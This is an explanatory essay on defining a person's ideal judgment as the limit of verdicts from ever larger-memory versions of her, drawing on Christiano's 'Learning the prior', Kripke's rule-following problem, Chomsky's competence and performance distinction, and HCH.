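# Defining a person's ideal judgment as the limit of ever larger memory

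## What is the proposal, and what problem would it solve?

Imitation learning trains an AI system to do what people do. Developers collect examples of human behaviour, such as an expert's answers to written questions, and adjust the system until its output matches them. The behaviour they train it to reproduce is called the imitation target. Developers can usually get the target easily, by asking people questions and recording their replies. But some questions depend on more material than any person can take in, so there is no reply to record. One possible solution is to imagine a sequence of human-like reasoners, each with more memory than the last, and use as the target whatever their answers approach as the memory grows without end.

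One reason to train an AI to match a person's judgment is safety. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. A faithful copy of a decent person should do roughly what a decent person would do. But the copy knows only what that person could have worked out, while a competing system that learns directly from the data doesn't have that limit.

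### How much a person can take in

Suppose the question concerns a text of a trillion words. Brysbaert (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants in *How many words do we read per minute* and estimated that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, reading a trillion words would take about 8,000 years without breaks for sleep. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years finishes 7,280 books. At 100,000 words each, those books would contain less than a thousandth as many words as the text.

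A longer life would not be enough, because a reader who reached the last page would no longer have the first in mind. Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its size at seven items, plus or minus two, and Chase and Simon later found that the size of an item varies with expertise. Deliberate thought is also slow. Zheng and Meister, whose figures appear in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, while a billion arrive through the senses. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the unconscious control of movement carries far more, but they do not dispute the limit for deliberate thought, which judging a long text requires.

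Capacity, or n, is how much a reasoner can hold and use at once. For a person it might be measured in Miller's items, while the natural measure for a language model is its context window, the text it can work with at one time, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Many frontier models have windows of roughly 256,000 tokens or more, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). Even at one token per word, a trillion words would fill a 256,000-token window almost four million times.

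Paying more people to read more pages does not obviously help. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human judgment as a channel of limited capacity and proves that, in this model, the error of a system that learns from human feedback has a floor. If the complexity of the values and the capacity stay fixed, extra labels cannot reduce the error below that floor. More complex values need more capacity. Real annotators may differ from this idealized channel, but the result fits the case of the long text, where a million readers with a million pages each would form opinions only of their own parts, not of the whole.

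### Learning the prior

*Learning the prior* (Paul Christiano, 2020) describes a specific case of the difficulty. It starts with a set D of past questions x and their known answers y, and a set D* of new questions whose answers matter for planning. The standard method fits a neural network to D and runs it on D*. How the network generalizes to the new questions depends on its architecture and the details of training, and its answers may be nothing like what a sensible person would conclude from the same data. If D were small, a person could read it, learn its lessons and make the forecasts herself. But D may hold billions of examples, far more than she has time to read.

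Christiano's way round is to put a text, Z, between the person and the data. Z contains background material: some models for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions, guesses at important quantities. The person never reads D. She answers questions about Z, networks learn to predict her answers, and a search looks for the Z that maximizes

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), with the sum running over every pair (x, y) in D.

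For the first term, she judges how probable Z is before seeing any data. For the second, she takes Z as true and judges how probable the answer y is for a single question x. The network f learns to match these conditional judgments, so nobody has to collect billions of them. If the data points are independent given Z, the sum of the two terms is Bayes's rule in logarithms, up to a constant. The winning text, Z*, is then the background she would have found most probable if she could have updated on all of D. (Christiano also wanted Z to express uncertainty, for example that a disease's reproduction number lies somewhere between 2 and 3.) Finally, people use Z* to forecast a random sample of D*, and a last network learns from those forecasts to predict what people would say about the rest.

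Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, gives an example with dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs stand on grass. One candidate for Z describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says that many white pixels in the bottom half of the picture indicate a husky. Both fit the labelled photographs perfectly, so the second term cannot separate them, but the first term favours the wolf-like description because any person finds the white-pixel theory absurd. Barnes describes the hoped-for result as "how a human would answer if they'd learnt from all the data".

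If Z is a few pages about dogs, a person can read and judge all of it. But Z may have to be enormous to compete with a network that has learned from all of D, and Christiano considers a text trillions of words long. He later came to expect a Z closer in size to the network's own parameters, which is still far more than anyone could read. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that this affects the two terms differently. A person can still label a photograph, because she needs only the small part of Z about similar dogs, which a search tool could find for her. But she can't say how probable Z is, because she would have to judge all of it.

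She might try to judge the statements one by one and combine the results. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) explains why this goes wrong. Suppose Z contains four near-paraphrases of the sentence about huskies, along with the sentence "Tomatoes are usually red", and she gives each of the five a probability of 0.9. The paraphrases are almost always true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9. Adding the tomatoes brings it to about 0.8. If she multiplied all five numbers as if they were independent, she would get 0.59. The error grows with more statements. A thousand paraphrases of one statement with probability 0.99 have a joint probability near 0.99, but multiplying would give about 0.00004. She also can't sort the statements by topic first, because a language model can produce a chain of sentences that leads from huskies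 to tomatoes in steps too small to mark where one topic ends.

Irving hoped that it might be enough to consider some fixed number of statements at a time, so that the probability of the whole would follow from the probabilities of all its small subsets. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this cannot be literally true. With the events "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4", any two happen together with probability 1/4, and so do all three. If the last event is replaced with "2 or 3", each pair still has probability 1/4, but all three can no longer happen at once. A judge who sees only pairs cannot tell the two cases apart, and similar examples exist for larger groups. Shah suggested that two AI debaters could keep halving Z until they disagreed about a single sentence. That greatly narrows the dispute, but someone must still determine how probable the sentence is given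 everything else in Z, and Shah agreed that a person could not immediately do so.

Christiano's own remedy for a large Z is to help the person judge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes two methods of doing this. Iterated amplification combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard question, and in debate two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Both methods divide a large judgment into parts that a person with ordinary memory can handle. They may yet work here, but the paraphrases and the die give some reason to fear that a judgment of Z can't be divided so neatly. The alternative is to keep the judgment whole and enlarge the person's memory.

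### The limit of the verdicts

For each capacity n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, let stage n be a reasoner with capacity n who otherwise resembles the actual person as closely as possible. A rule that says how her reasoning continues at capacities she does not have is an extension. Let q be a question and J_n(q) the verdict of stage n on it, either yes or no or a number between 0 and 1. The proposal takes as the imitation target, for each question separately, the limit verdict

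J(q) = lim J_n(q) as n → ∞.

A yes-or-no verdict settles if it stops changing after some stage. A numerical verdict settles on a value v if, for every margin of error, however small, there is a stage after which all the verdicts are within that margin of v. An easy question might settle at n = 5 and a hard one at n = 10 billion, and there may be no single capacity that is enough for all questions.

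The proposal takes a limit, even though Christiano's Z is finite however long it is, because a thinker needs room to work as well as room for the text. A text of K statements has 2^K subsets, any of which might contain an unnoticed dependence like the one in the die example. A reasoner who can already hold the whole text could therefore still change her mind if she had space to compare more subsets. Any particular stopping point would also need its own defence. Taking the limit avoids that choice, and if the verdict settles early, the limit gives the same verdict.

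### The dossier

A dossier contains an endless numbered list of considerations for and against a claim, and at stage n the person can weigh the first n together. The first consideration counts in favour with weight 1, the second against with weight 1/2, the third in favour with weight 1/3, the fourth against with weight 1/4, and so on. At stage n, the support for the claim is the total weight in favour minus the total weight against among the first n considerations, and the person answers yes if the support exceeds 0.5.

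| Stage n | Weight of consideration n | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.000 | yes |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0.500 | no |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.833 | yes |
| 4 | −1/4 | 0.583 | yes |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.783 | yes |

The support alternately rises and falls, each time by a smaller amount, and converges to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. After n considerations it is off by less than the next weight, 1/(n + 1), so it is within 0.01 by stage 99. The yes-or-no verdict settles much sooner. The totals at even stages are the low ones, and they rise steadily from 0.5 at stage 2, so the verdict is yes at every stage from the third on. At stage 2 the arithmetic is correct, but the verdict is no because the stage ends right after the strongest objection. A person with Miller's seven slots would find support of about 0.760 and answer yes.

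The example fixes the dossier's weights in advance to show how the limit behaves when considerations don't interact. A reasoner could therefore add the weights one at a time and remember only a running total. Real considerations do interact. For example, the fourth paraphrase about huskies adds nothing to the first three. This is why it matters how many considerations the reasoner can weigh together.

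### What the proposal needs

The proposal needs four things before it can name a target.

- Each stage needs a definition. The philosopher Saul Kripke doubted that facts about an actual person settle what she would say with an enlarged brain, and in the dossier the difficulty vanishes only because every stage comes supplied with its weights. A lot rides on this, because a limit ignores any finite number of early terms. Reverse the verdicts of the first thousand stages and the limit stays where it was. The real person's own verdicts therefore affect the target only through the extension.
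- The verdicts need to settle. Nothing in the idea of a larger memory rules out a reasoner who changes her mind for ever.
- There has to be one limit. If the limit verdict differs according to the order or manner in which she acquired the capacity, it shows path dependence, and somebody must choose a path before there is a target at all.
- People need a reason to care about the limit. A reasoner who grows more stubborn with every added slot will settle too, and nobody should want an AI system to copy her.

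### Its nearest relatives

No published text appears to state this proposal in full, so the version here is a reconstruction, though several existing ideas come close. As *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) summarizes it, Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, from 2004, aims at what humanity would collectively want if it were more rational, knowledgeable and united. That proposal improves people in several respects and asks about their wishes, whereas the memory version enlarges only one person's memory and asks for her verdicts. *Position* objects that Yudkowsky's standard of correctness is still whatever the idealized people would want, so applying it requires solving the whole extrapolation problem first. The same objection applies to the memory version, since its standard is the opinion of reasoners whom nobody can consult. In Christiano's HCH ("humans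 consulting HCH"), a person can put questions to copies of herself, who can do the same in turn. HCH also grows without bound, but by adding people rather than memory.

*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026), a neuroscience paper, is the closest formal parallel. It studies machines that keep a learned rule while their memory grows. The simplest task is to repeat a string of symbols backwards. A learner that stores each symbol by its position, and has trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, has never encountered position 41. Another learner moves a counter up as it reads the string and down as it produces the output, and at each step it retrieves what it read when the counter last had its current value. It uses only whether two counter values match, not the values themselves, so strings of length two already contain every situation it will face. He and Wu built the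 memory by hand and let the machine learn only the rule that controls it. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with a larger memory installed afterwards, the machine reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

That is a very clear case of "the same reasoner with more memory", because the rule stays fixed and only the memory grows. But reversing a string has a correct answer that doesn't depend on who does it, whereas weighing a dossier has no such answer. We also can't identify which part of a person is memory as exactly as the designers could with their machine.

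## Does "the same person with more memory" describe one reasoner?

Philosophers have argued since Saul Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) about whether the facts about an actual person settle what she would do with a larger memory. Most of the argument concerns the meaning of a plus sign, which looks far simpler than judgment.

### Plus and quus

Suppose a woman has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells her that the answer should have been 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus. Guardo (2023), in *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein’s Challenge*, quotes the definition, which in words is:

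x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

So 30 quus 40 is 70 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as in addition, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's idea is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks which fact that is. (He expounds the argument as Wittgenstein's problem struck him and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out, does not actually endorse it.)

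A disposition is a readiness to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird imagine two speakers, Don, who means plus, and Van, who means quus. Neither has ever come across 68 + 57, but Don would answer 125 and Van would answer 5. Semantic dispositionalism is the view that such differences in disposition determine what people mean by their words.

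This works for 68 + 57, but it has a problem with larger numbers. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before she finished reading them. If someone asked her to add two of these, she might shrug instead of giving their sum. If we raise the threshold in the definition of quus from 57 to a number that no human could ever take in, Don and Van will respond alike to every question that either of them could live to answer, although one means plus and the other doesn't. The trouble is that a person's dispositions cover only a finite part of the addition table. Philosophers call this the problem of finitude, but the name is a little misleading, as Guardo (2012) explains in *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions*, because the number of dispositions doesn't matter. Even a vase has infinitely many, since it can break in infinitely many slightly different ways.

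Kripke thought that speculation about what she would answer with a bigger brain and a longer life belonged to "science fiction writers and futurologists". His objection is that it is circular to assume she would give the right sum. There are many possible versions of her with bigger brains. Some would go on adding for ever, and others would start answering 5 at some enormous number. We could rule out the ones who answer 5 only if we already knew that she meant addition, which her dispositions were supposed to tell us.

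The memory proposal has the same problem. A person who can weigh seven considerations together has more than one possible successor when judging the dossier from the last section. One totals the weights at every stage. Another totals the weights through stage 56 and answers no at every later stage. Both agree with the actual person at every capacity she has, but the limit verdict is yes for the first and no for the second. Her own verdicts can't determine which limit verdict is hers, because a limit doesn't depend on the early terms.

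### Is unlimited memory like an ideal gas?

Jerry Fodor answered Kripke in 1990 by pointing out that scientists idealize all the time. *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko, 2008) describes the exchange. Fodor proposed the law that if we had unbounded memory then, other things being equal, we could compute m + n for any m and n. He compared it with laws about gases whose molecules collide with perfect elasticity. Real molecules attract one another electrically, and nobody has much idea what a universe without electrical forces would be like, but physicists accept the laws anyway. Fodor argued that to accept a law, we need to know only the particular "if … then" that it supports, not everything else that would happen if its conditions came true.

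Martin Kusch replied in 2005 that the ideal gas law has three advantages over Fodor's law. It belongs to an established theory, the kinetic theory of gases, while Fodor's law belongs to none. Experimenters can get close to the values the gas law predicts, but Fodor's law covers numbers far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so no experiment could approach them. Physicists can also make the gas law more accurate by putting back what it leaves out, as van der Waals did when he allowed for the attraction between molecules, whereas it is unclear what a more realistic version of Fodor's law would look like. Kusch also saw no reason to think that a person's disposition to add would survive in a brain the size of a universe.

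Kowalenko defends Fodor. He says a new law may come before the theory it belongs to, so Kusch can't demand that the theory already exist. He also denies that a good idealization has to approach the facts step by step, using an example from the philosopher Ronald Laymon. A hundred forces act on a particle along one line. The first 99 are equally strong and alternate in direction, and the last is twice as strong as the others. A scientist who discovers them in order will calculate a total of 1, then 0, then 1, and so on, reaching 1 after the ninety-ninth. The hundredth force changes the total to 3 or −1. Each discovery made the model more realistic, but the total didn't get steadily closer to the right answer. Kowalenko concludes that scientists often idealize to isolate one real cause, here the ability to add, and that they can succeed even if the result predicts behaviour badly. The example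 is less helpful to the memory proposal, which requires us to learn something about late stages from early ones.

Kowalenko also offers evidence that memory and the understanding of arithmetic are separate systems. He combines two studies in which adults made errors on about 1% of single-digit sums, 18% of problems with three small numbers, and 28% of problems when the numbers had two digits. He thinks people are trying to add in every case and fail more often as they run out of working memory. It would be much more contrived to suppose that they are correctly computing some other function that matches addition for small numbers. He also cites Rivera and colleagues (2005), who found that reaction times fell with age while accuracy had no correlation with it. He infers that memory becomes more efficient as children grow up while their grasp of arithmetic stays much the same, and he compares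 a small memory to a speed limiter on a powerful engine.

This is decent evidence that people are adding, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with far more memory. The error rates come from different studies with different kinds of problem, and the gap in memory between a child and an adult is tiny compared with the gaps in the proposal. Kowalenko himself asks "who is to know" what would happen if memory grew beyond all proportion. Kripke had also considered and rejected the appeal to simplicity. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *The Goodman-Kripke Paradox* (2003), Kowalenko warned that any claim about a disposition is true under the right ideal conditions. For example, a man who knows no Finnish would speak it perfectly in conditions that include his having learned it. Somebody therefore has to say which idealizations are allowed.

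The speed limiter also raises the question of whether the limited memory is part of the person. C. B. Martin and John Heil suggested that people have the disposition to add any two numbers but something interferes with it, the way packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Handfield and Bird object that the packing is outside the glass. They compare two men who drink milk. Joon's body doesn't produce lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar, so he mixes some into his drink, but he is still lactose intolerant. Jim's body produces lactase, and nobody would say that he is lactose intolerant with a built-in antidote. A poor memory is built in like Jim's lactase, so on this view a woman whose memory is too small for a sum lacks the disposition to give the answer.

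But their own example of a nuclear pile shows that an object's dispositions depend on what one counts as part of it. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to melt down, but the same uranium together with its control rods and the mechanism that drops them is not. Likewise, the woman as a whole may lack the disposition to add enormous numbers while some part of her has it. An engineer can identify the control rods. To define stage n, someone would likewise have to identify the woman's memory limits and say what would remain without them.

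### Long sums from short steps

Another group of replies does without the bigger brain. Simon Blackburn (1984), Tomoji Shogenji (1993) and Jared Warren (2020) all start from small tasks that a person can do now and build the large ones out of them. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, describes Warren's version in detail. It distinguishes three kinds of disposition:

- A simple disposition gives the answer directly, as with 2 + 3.
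- A complex disposition gives it after intermediate steps. Asked for 1,091 + 2,906, a person adds 1 and 6, then 9 and 0, and so on until she has 3,997.
- A composite disposition covers sums that she would not live to finish. For each column of digits, she is disposed to do that column correctly if she reaches it. Having all these linked dispositions at once is what it means to have the composite one.

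The column method shows why this is plausible. At each column she adds two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so only 200 cases (10 × 10 × 2) can come up. A person who can handle those cases and knows to move one column to the left needs only time and paper to do a sum with a trillion digits. She already has these abilities, so nobody has to guess what she would do with extra brain matter. Van can do the columns too, but he also needs an instruction to check the size of the numbers before he starts, which the ordinary method doesn't include.

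Opinion about the problem of finitude is still divided. *Rule-following and finitude* treats Kripke's attack on dispositional theories as convincingly established, whereas Guardo finds Warren's answer to it promising but objects to how Warren handles mistakes. Because people miscalculate when they are tired or drunk, Warren counts a disposition only if the person gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of cases, tends to get it again when she rechecks, and has nothing interfering with her thinking. Guardo asks why these dispositions should determine what she means. She may also be disposed, here and now, to answer 5 if asked for 68 + 57 while on LSD, and that is just as much a fact about her. Warren can't say that the sober answer counts because it is right, since his theory is supposed to explain what makes an answer right. Guardo also rejects the replies that it counts because she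 would give it in ideal or standard conditions.

A developer who wants an imitation target has an easier task than Warren because she doesn't have to explain what meaning is. She can choose to copy the sober, rechecked answers simply because she wants those. But she also needs to know how the short steps fit together, and while schoolbooks explain this for addition, nobody has written such instructions for weighing a dossier.

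### Ignoring memory instead of enlarging it

Podlaskowski and Jones (2012), in *Idealizing, Abstracting, And Semantic Dispositionalism*, distinguish optimal conditions from idealized conditions, which are often conflated in the debate. Optimal conditions are favourable circumstances for the person as she is, such as a quiet room, while idealized conditions give her traits she doesn't have, such as unlimited memory. Optimal conditions can remove a distraction, but they don't solve the problem of finitude, since she couldn't hold a trillion digits in mind even in the quietest room.

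Idealized conditions create a different difficulty, which Podlaskowski and Jones call the Problem of Multiplicity. The same trait can be idealized in more than one way. A physicist can treat the Earth as a perfect sphere, a single point or a flat surface. Similarly, we could give a person unlimited memory in a carbon-based brain or a silicon-based one, and the carbon version might add while the silicon version quadds. To prefer the carbon version because it adds, we would again have to know already what the person meant.

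One proposed solution is to leave memory out of the model. A model of the planets' orbits leaves out their temperatures rather than setting them to zero or infinity, and there is only one way to leave something out. In the same way, a model of a person could leave out how much she can remember and keep whatever makes her competent with the plus sign. On this proposal, she is like a computer that has the right hardware to run a game but lacks a good enough monitor to display it.

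This doesn't supply the sequence that the memory proposal needs, because each stage has a definite memory capacity and is therefore an idealization. It might supply the end point without the sequence, but only if memory has no bearing on the competence in question. Podlaskowski and Jones, who are discussing competence with words, leave that to empirical research. Competence in weighing evidence might well depend on how much evidence a person can hold in mind at once.

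Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism Without Exceptions*, thinks that Kripke's opponents set themselves a harder task than they needed to. To mean prime by "prime", a person only has to accept something basic that serves as a definition. She doesn't have to be able to tell whether any given number is prime. For "plus", what she accepts might be a simple inference about counting: if a bowl holds m apples and n pears, and nothing is both an apple and a pear, then it holds m + n apples and pears in total. If Båve is right, a modest disposition is enough to determine which function she means, and that function determines every sum, however large.

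For addition, then, a developer can define stage n as the column method with room for n columns, without settling the whole dispute. Two numbers of k digits have a sum of at most k + 1 digits, so the verdict stops changing by stage k + 1. Addition also has a standard of correctness independent of the method. If an enlarged brain answered 5 to some gigantic sum, we would conclude that the brain had gone wrong, and a proof could show it.

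### Same grammar, more memory

The idea that memory can limit what people do without limiting what they know had its greatest success in linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of her language, from performance, her actual use of it. In a 1965 passage that Kowalenko quotes, Chomsky describes an ideal speaker unaffected by "such grammatically irrelevant conditions as memory limitations". In 1963, he and George Miller, the psychologist who had estimated the capacity of working memory at about seven items, used the limits of memory to explain why people can't follow some grammatical sentences.

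Consider a sentence with two nested clauses:

"The clerk the lawyer the judge admired trusted resigned."

It is hard to read, but a reader can decode it with a simple procedure. The reader stores each noun as it arrives. When a verb arrives, the reader removes the latest noun from the store and makes it the subject. If any nouns are left, the latest of those is the object.

| Word read | Nouns in the store afterwards | What the reader learns |
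|---|---|---|
| clerk | clerk | |
| lawyer | clerk, lawyer | |
| judge | clerk, lawyer, judge | |
| admired | clerk, lawyer | The judge admired the lawyer. |
| trusted | clerk | The lawyer trusted the clerk. |
| resigned | none | The clerk resigned. |

The store never holds more than three nouns. Now take four nested clauses:

"The clerk the lawyer the judge the senator the reporter quoted appointed admired trusted resigned."

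The same procedure works, but it needs room for five nouns. Suppose a reader has room for only three and forgets the oldest noun whenever a new one won't fit. By the time she reaches the first verb, she has forgotten the clerk and the lawyer. She can still work out that the reporter quoted the senator and that the senator appointed the judge. She knows that the judge admired somebody, but not whom, and she has no subjects left for the last two verbs.

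She can follow the events themselves. She will have no trouble with "The reporter quoted the senator, who appointed the judge, who admired the lawyer, who trusted the clerk, who resigned," which describes the same events but never makes her keep track of more than two people at once. She could also decode the nested version with a pencil, by writing down the nouns and crossing them out, without another grammar lesson.

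"Same grammar, more memory" therefore has a clear sense. The procedure doesn't specify the size of the store, so we can state it separately and run it with three, five or five million places. The machine in He and Wu reversed a string in much the same way, and here too the verbs are matched with the nouns in reverse order.

Grammar is less secure than addition because linguists have to infer its rules from what speakers say and accept. A grammar that forbids more than three nested clauses would fit ordinary speech about as well as one with no limit. The unlimited grammar is simpler, and it explains why a pencil helps people follow deeper nesting. But Kripke doubted that anyone could sort a speaker's dispositions into competence and error without assuming what she means. And if English speakers with enormous memories turned out to reject four nested clauses, no proof could show that they were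 wrong about English. So stage n is well defined once linguists have settled on a grammar, and their reasons for choosing it are good but not conclusive.

### Weighing reasons

A person may have a fixed way of weighing reasons that her small memory only stops her from applying to long dossiers, just as it stops her from applying her grammar to very long sentences. But her way of weighing may also have developed to suit a small memory. Someone who can hold only seven considerations in mind learns to drop minor points, lump similar ones together and stop looking once one side is well ahead. With more memory, she might keep these habits or abandon them.

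The choice can change the limit verdict. Return to the dossier, with its weights of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, and suppose that she now answers yes only if the support exceeds 0.7. At stage 7 the support is about 0.760, so she answers yes. Here are two descriptions of what she is doing:

- She adds up all the considerations she can hold.
- She adds up the considerations she can hold, but ignores any that is less than a seventh as heavy as the heaviest.

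The two descriptions agree through stage 7. If she adds up everything, the support falls to 0.635 at stage 8, and she changes her mind repeatedly until stage 72. After that, her answer is always no, because the support is approaching 0.693. If she ignores the trifles, the support stays at 0.760 and her answer is always yes.

Nobody would seriously attribute a function as bizarre as quus to anyone, but both of these descriptions fit ordinary people. She may ignore trifles only because her memory is small, and be glad to take everything into account if she could. Or she may think, as many people do, that good judgment means not letting a heap of petty objections outweigh one serious reason. She may also have both reasons and never have needed to separate them, since with seven places they lead to the same judgments. We could ask her, but she would also be limited to seven places when she answered.

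The way people do arithmetic changes as they grow up. In a model that Kowalenko describes, a young child works out 4 + 3 by starting at 4 and counting up three times, while an adult usually just remembers the answer. This change is harmless because both methods give 7, and we could tell if one of them didn't. But when a person changes how she weighs reasons, her verdict may change too, and there may be no independent answer to check it against.

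The pencil example also gives less support here than it did before. Someone adding two long numbers looks at one column and a carry at a time, and someone decoding a nested sentence looks at one verb and the last two nouns. The store can grow as large as we like, but each step stays small enough for the actual person to do herself. Whether she could do each step is a good test of whether we have enlarged a store or changed a procedure. A reasoner who weighs n considerations together fails this test because her steps grow with n. At stage 1,000 she has to see how a thousand considerations bear on one another, and the actual person has never done anything like that.

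We also can't work out the larger step from the smaller ones. The four-sided die in the last section showed that judgments about pairs don't determine judgments about triples, and the same is true at any size. Suppose a person can consider seven statements at a time, and there are eight, each with a probability of 1/2. She judges that any seven of them are independent, so all seven are true with probability 1/128. The probability that all eight are true could still be 1/256 if all eight are independent, 1/128 if the number of true statements must be even, or 0 if it must be odd. Her judgments about groups of up to seven are the same in all three cases. A person who could consider all eight at once might see that they aren't independent, even though independence may be the simplest guess.

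The proposal's first step is partly defined for judgment. If the considerations don't interact and their weights are already known, weighing them is just addition, and stage n is as clear as it was for sums. If they do interact, the definition needs an added rule for the steps that the actual person never takes. Without that rule, "the same person with more memory" describes many reasoners, who can disagree in the limit.

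## How could a sequence of larger-memory reasoners be built?

A person whose working memory holds seven items can't demonstrate how she would weigh a thousand considerations together, so anyone who wants a stage 1,000 has to construct it. One way is to enlarge her working memory. Three others leave it unchanged and give her help from notes and machines, from copies of herself, or from models trained to answer as she would.

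### A larger store in one brain

The most literal construction starts from a detailed model of one person's brain. The builder replaces the part that acts as working memory with a store that has n places, and changes nothing else. The model then receives a question q with its dossier and runs until it answers, and that answer is J_n(q). The person's knowledge, temperament and habits of inference stay human as n grows, and the limit is whatever verdict the model's answers approach.

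Nobody can yet model a brain this way, and the method is incomplete even in theory, because extra memory is useless unless something searches it. Seven considerations form 21 pairs. If she needs a second to check whether two considerations bear on each other, she can check every pair in 21 seconds. A thousand considerations form 499,500 pairs, which would take her almost six days, and a million would take about 16,000 years. The builder must therefore also give her far more time or the ability to compare many pairs at once, and that ability would change how she thinks.

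The builder also has to decide which parts of her to include. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of hunger. A hungry person is less charitable and reasons less well, so a good model might leave hunger out. But people's empathy seems to rest partly on their own capacity to suffer, so a good model might need to include hunger. Each seemingly technical choice of this kind is a judgment about what matters in ethical reasoning. Forgetting raises the same problem. Someone who forgets old grievances may be more forgiving as a result, and the builder has to decide whether this forgetting is a defect in her memory or part of her character.

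Still, this is the only one of the four constructions in which a single reasoner has all n considerations in mind at once.

### The same head with more paper and time

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, left the head alone. He wanted to give a powerful AI a precise goal without having to list what people value. (Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a way to find the right values instead of the values themselves.) Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a one-line version of the idea, in which the value of a possible world is how good a person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The 2012 proposal describes such a process:

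1. Make a mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Put the model in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power.
3. Let her reflect there for as long as she needs, with the help of anything she can build.
4. Take the measure of value that she finally arrives at, and have the AI try to make the world score as high on it as possible.

The AI would only have to reason about how the simulation would probably end, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute.

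Christiano's proposal describes one long reflection. It becomes a sequence if n measures how many pages of notes, how much computing and how many years the person has. These resources grow with n, while her working memory stays at the human size of seven items. The limit is what she would conclude with unlimited paper and time.

The same essay objects that the proposal replaces "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", a question about which nobody has good intuitions. Taking the limit answers this objection if her views eventually settle. The essay says they might, but that this could depend on the environment, such as whether it exposes her to a stressful event every so often.

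Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, and he did not think it was an adequate solution. In the online discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant predicted that a person locked in a box for life to answer a moral question would grow resentful and might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would first make herself a very pleasant place to work, and perhaps a community of emulations of herself and others to work with. He admitted that she would soon realize her situation was hypothetical, and that this might change her view of how much hypothetical people matter. Others worried that her early decisions about the environment would shape all the later ones, or that she would create an attractive companion and never start on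 the question.

Most of these objections concern isolation and unlimited power. They are much weaker against the next construction, in which each person only has to work for a day or two in an ordinary office.

### Copies who consult copies

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (2018) imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so in effect Hugh consults copies of himself. This is the HCH mentioned earlier, which Christiano considered his best precise account of "a human's enlightened judgment".

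Richard Kennaway asked in the comments how the process ever stops. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same. Limiting the depth fixes this:

HCH_0(q) = the person's answer to q when she works alone

HCH_n(q) = the person's answer to q when she can consult HCH_(n−1), for n ≥ 1

The number of people grows with n, but each of them stays an ordinary human. The limit is the answer that HCH_n(q) approaches as the tree gets deeper.

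In the dossier example, the person answers yes if the support exceeds 0.7. Suppose she can add up to seven numbers and consult up to seven copies of herself. At depth two, she divides the first 343 considerations into seven blocks of 49 and asks a different copy to total each one. The copy with the first block divides it into seven groups of seven weights and asks seven more copies to add one group each, without consulting anyone else. The first of these reports 0.760 and the second −0.101. All seven reports add up to 0.703, which the copy passes to the person at the top. She adds this to the totals of the other six blocks and gets 0.695, which is below 0.7, so she answers no.

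| Depth | People in the tree | Considerations covered | Support | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0.760 | yes |
| 1 | 8 | 49 | 0.703 | yes |
| 2 | 57 | 343 | 0.695 | no |
| 3 | 400 | 2,401 | 0.693 | no |

The verdict stays no from then on. A person working alone would have said yes, and no one in the tree handled more than seven numbers.

The method also works for tasks that don't come with a ready-made division. A commenter called Vaniver describes Hugh trying to prove a conjecture. He can't prove it directly, but he could with three lemmas, A, B and C, so he asks for a proof of each. The copy who receives A sees that it would follow from Aa, Ab and Ac, and the copy who receives Aa can prove it directly. Each copy then returns its answer to the copy who asked. The strategy needs each question to be easier than the one before. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, nobody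 does any work. If copies can ask one another questions in circles, the version of HCH without a depth limit has more than one solution, and a question about the depth itself might get a different answer at every stage.

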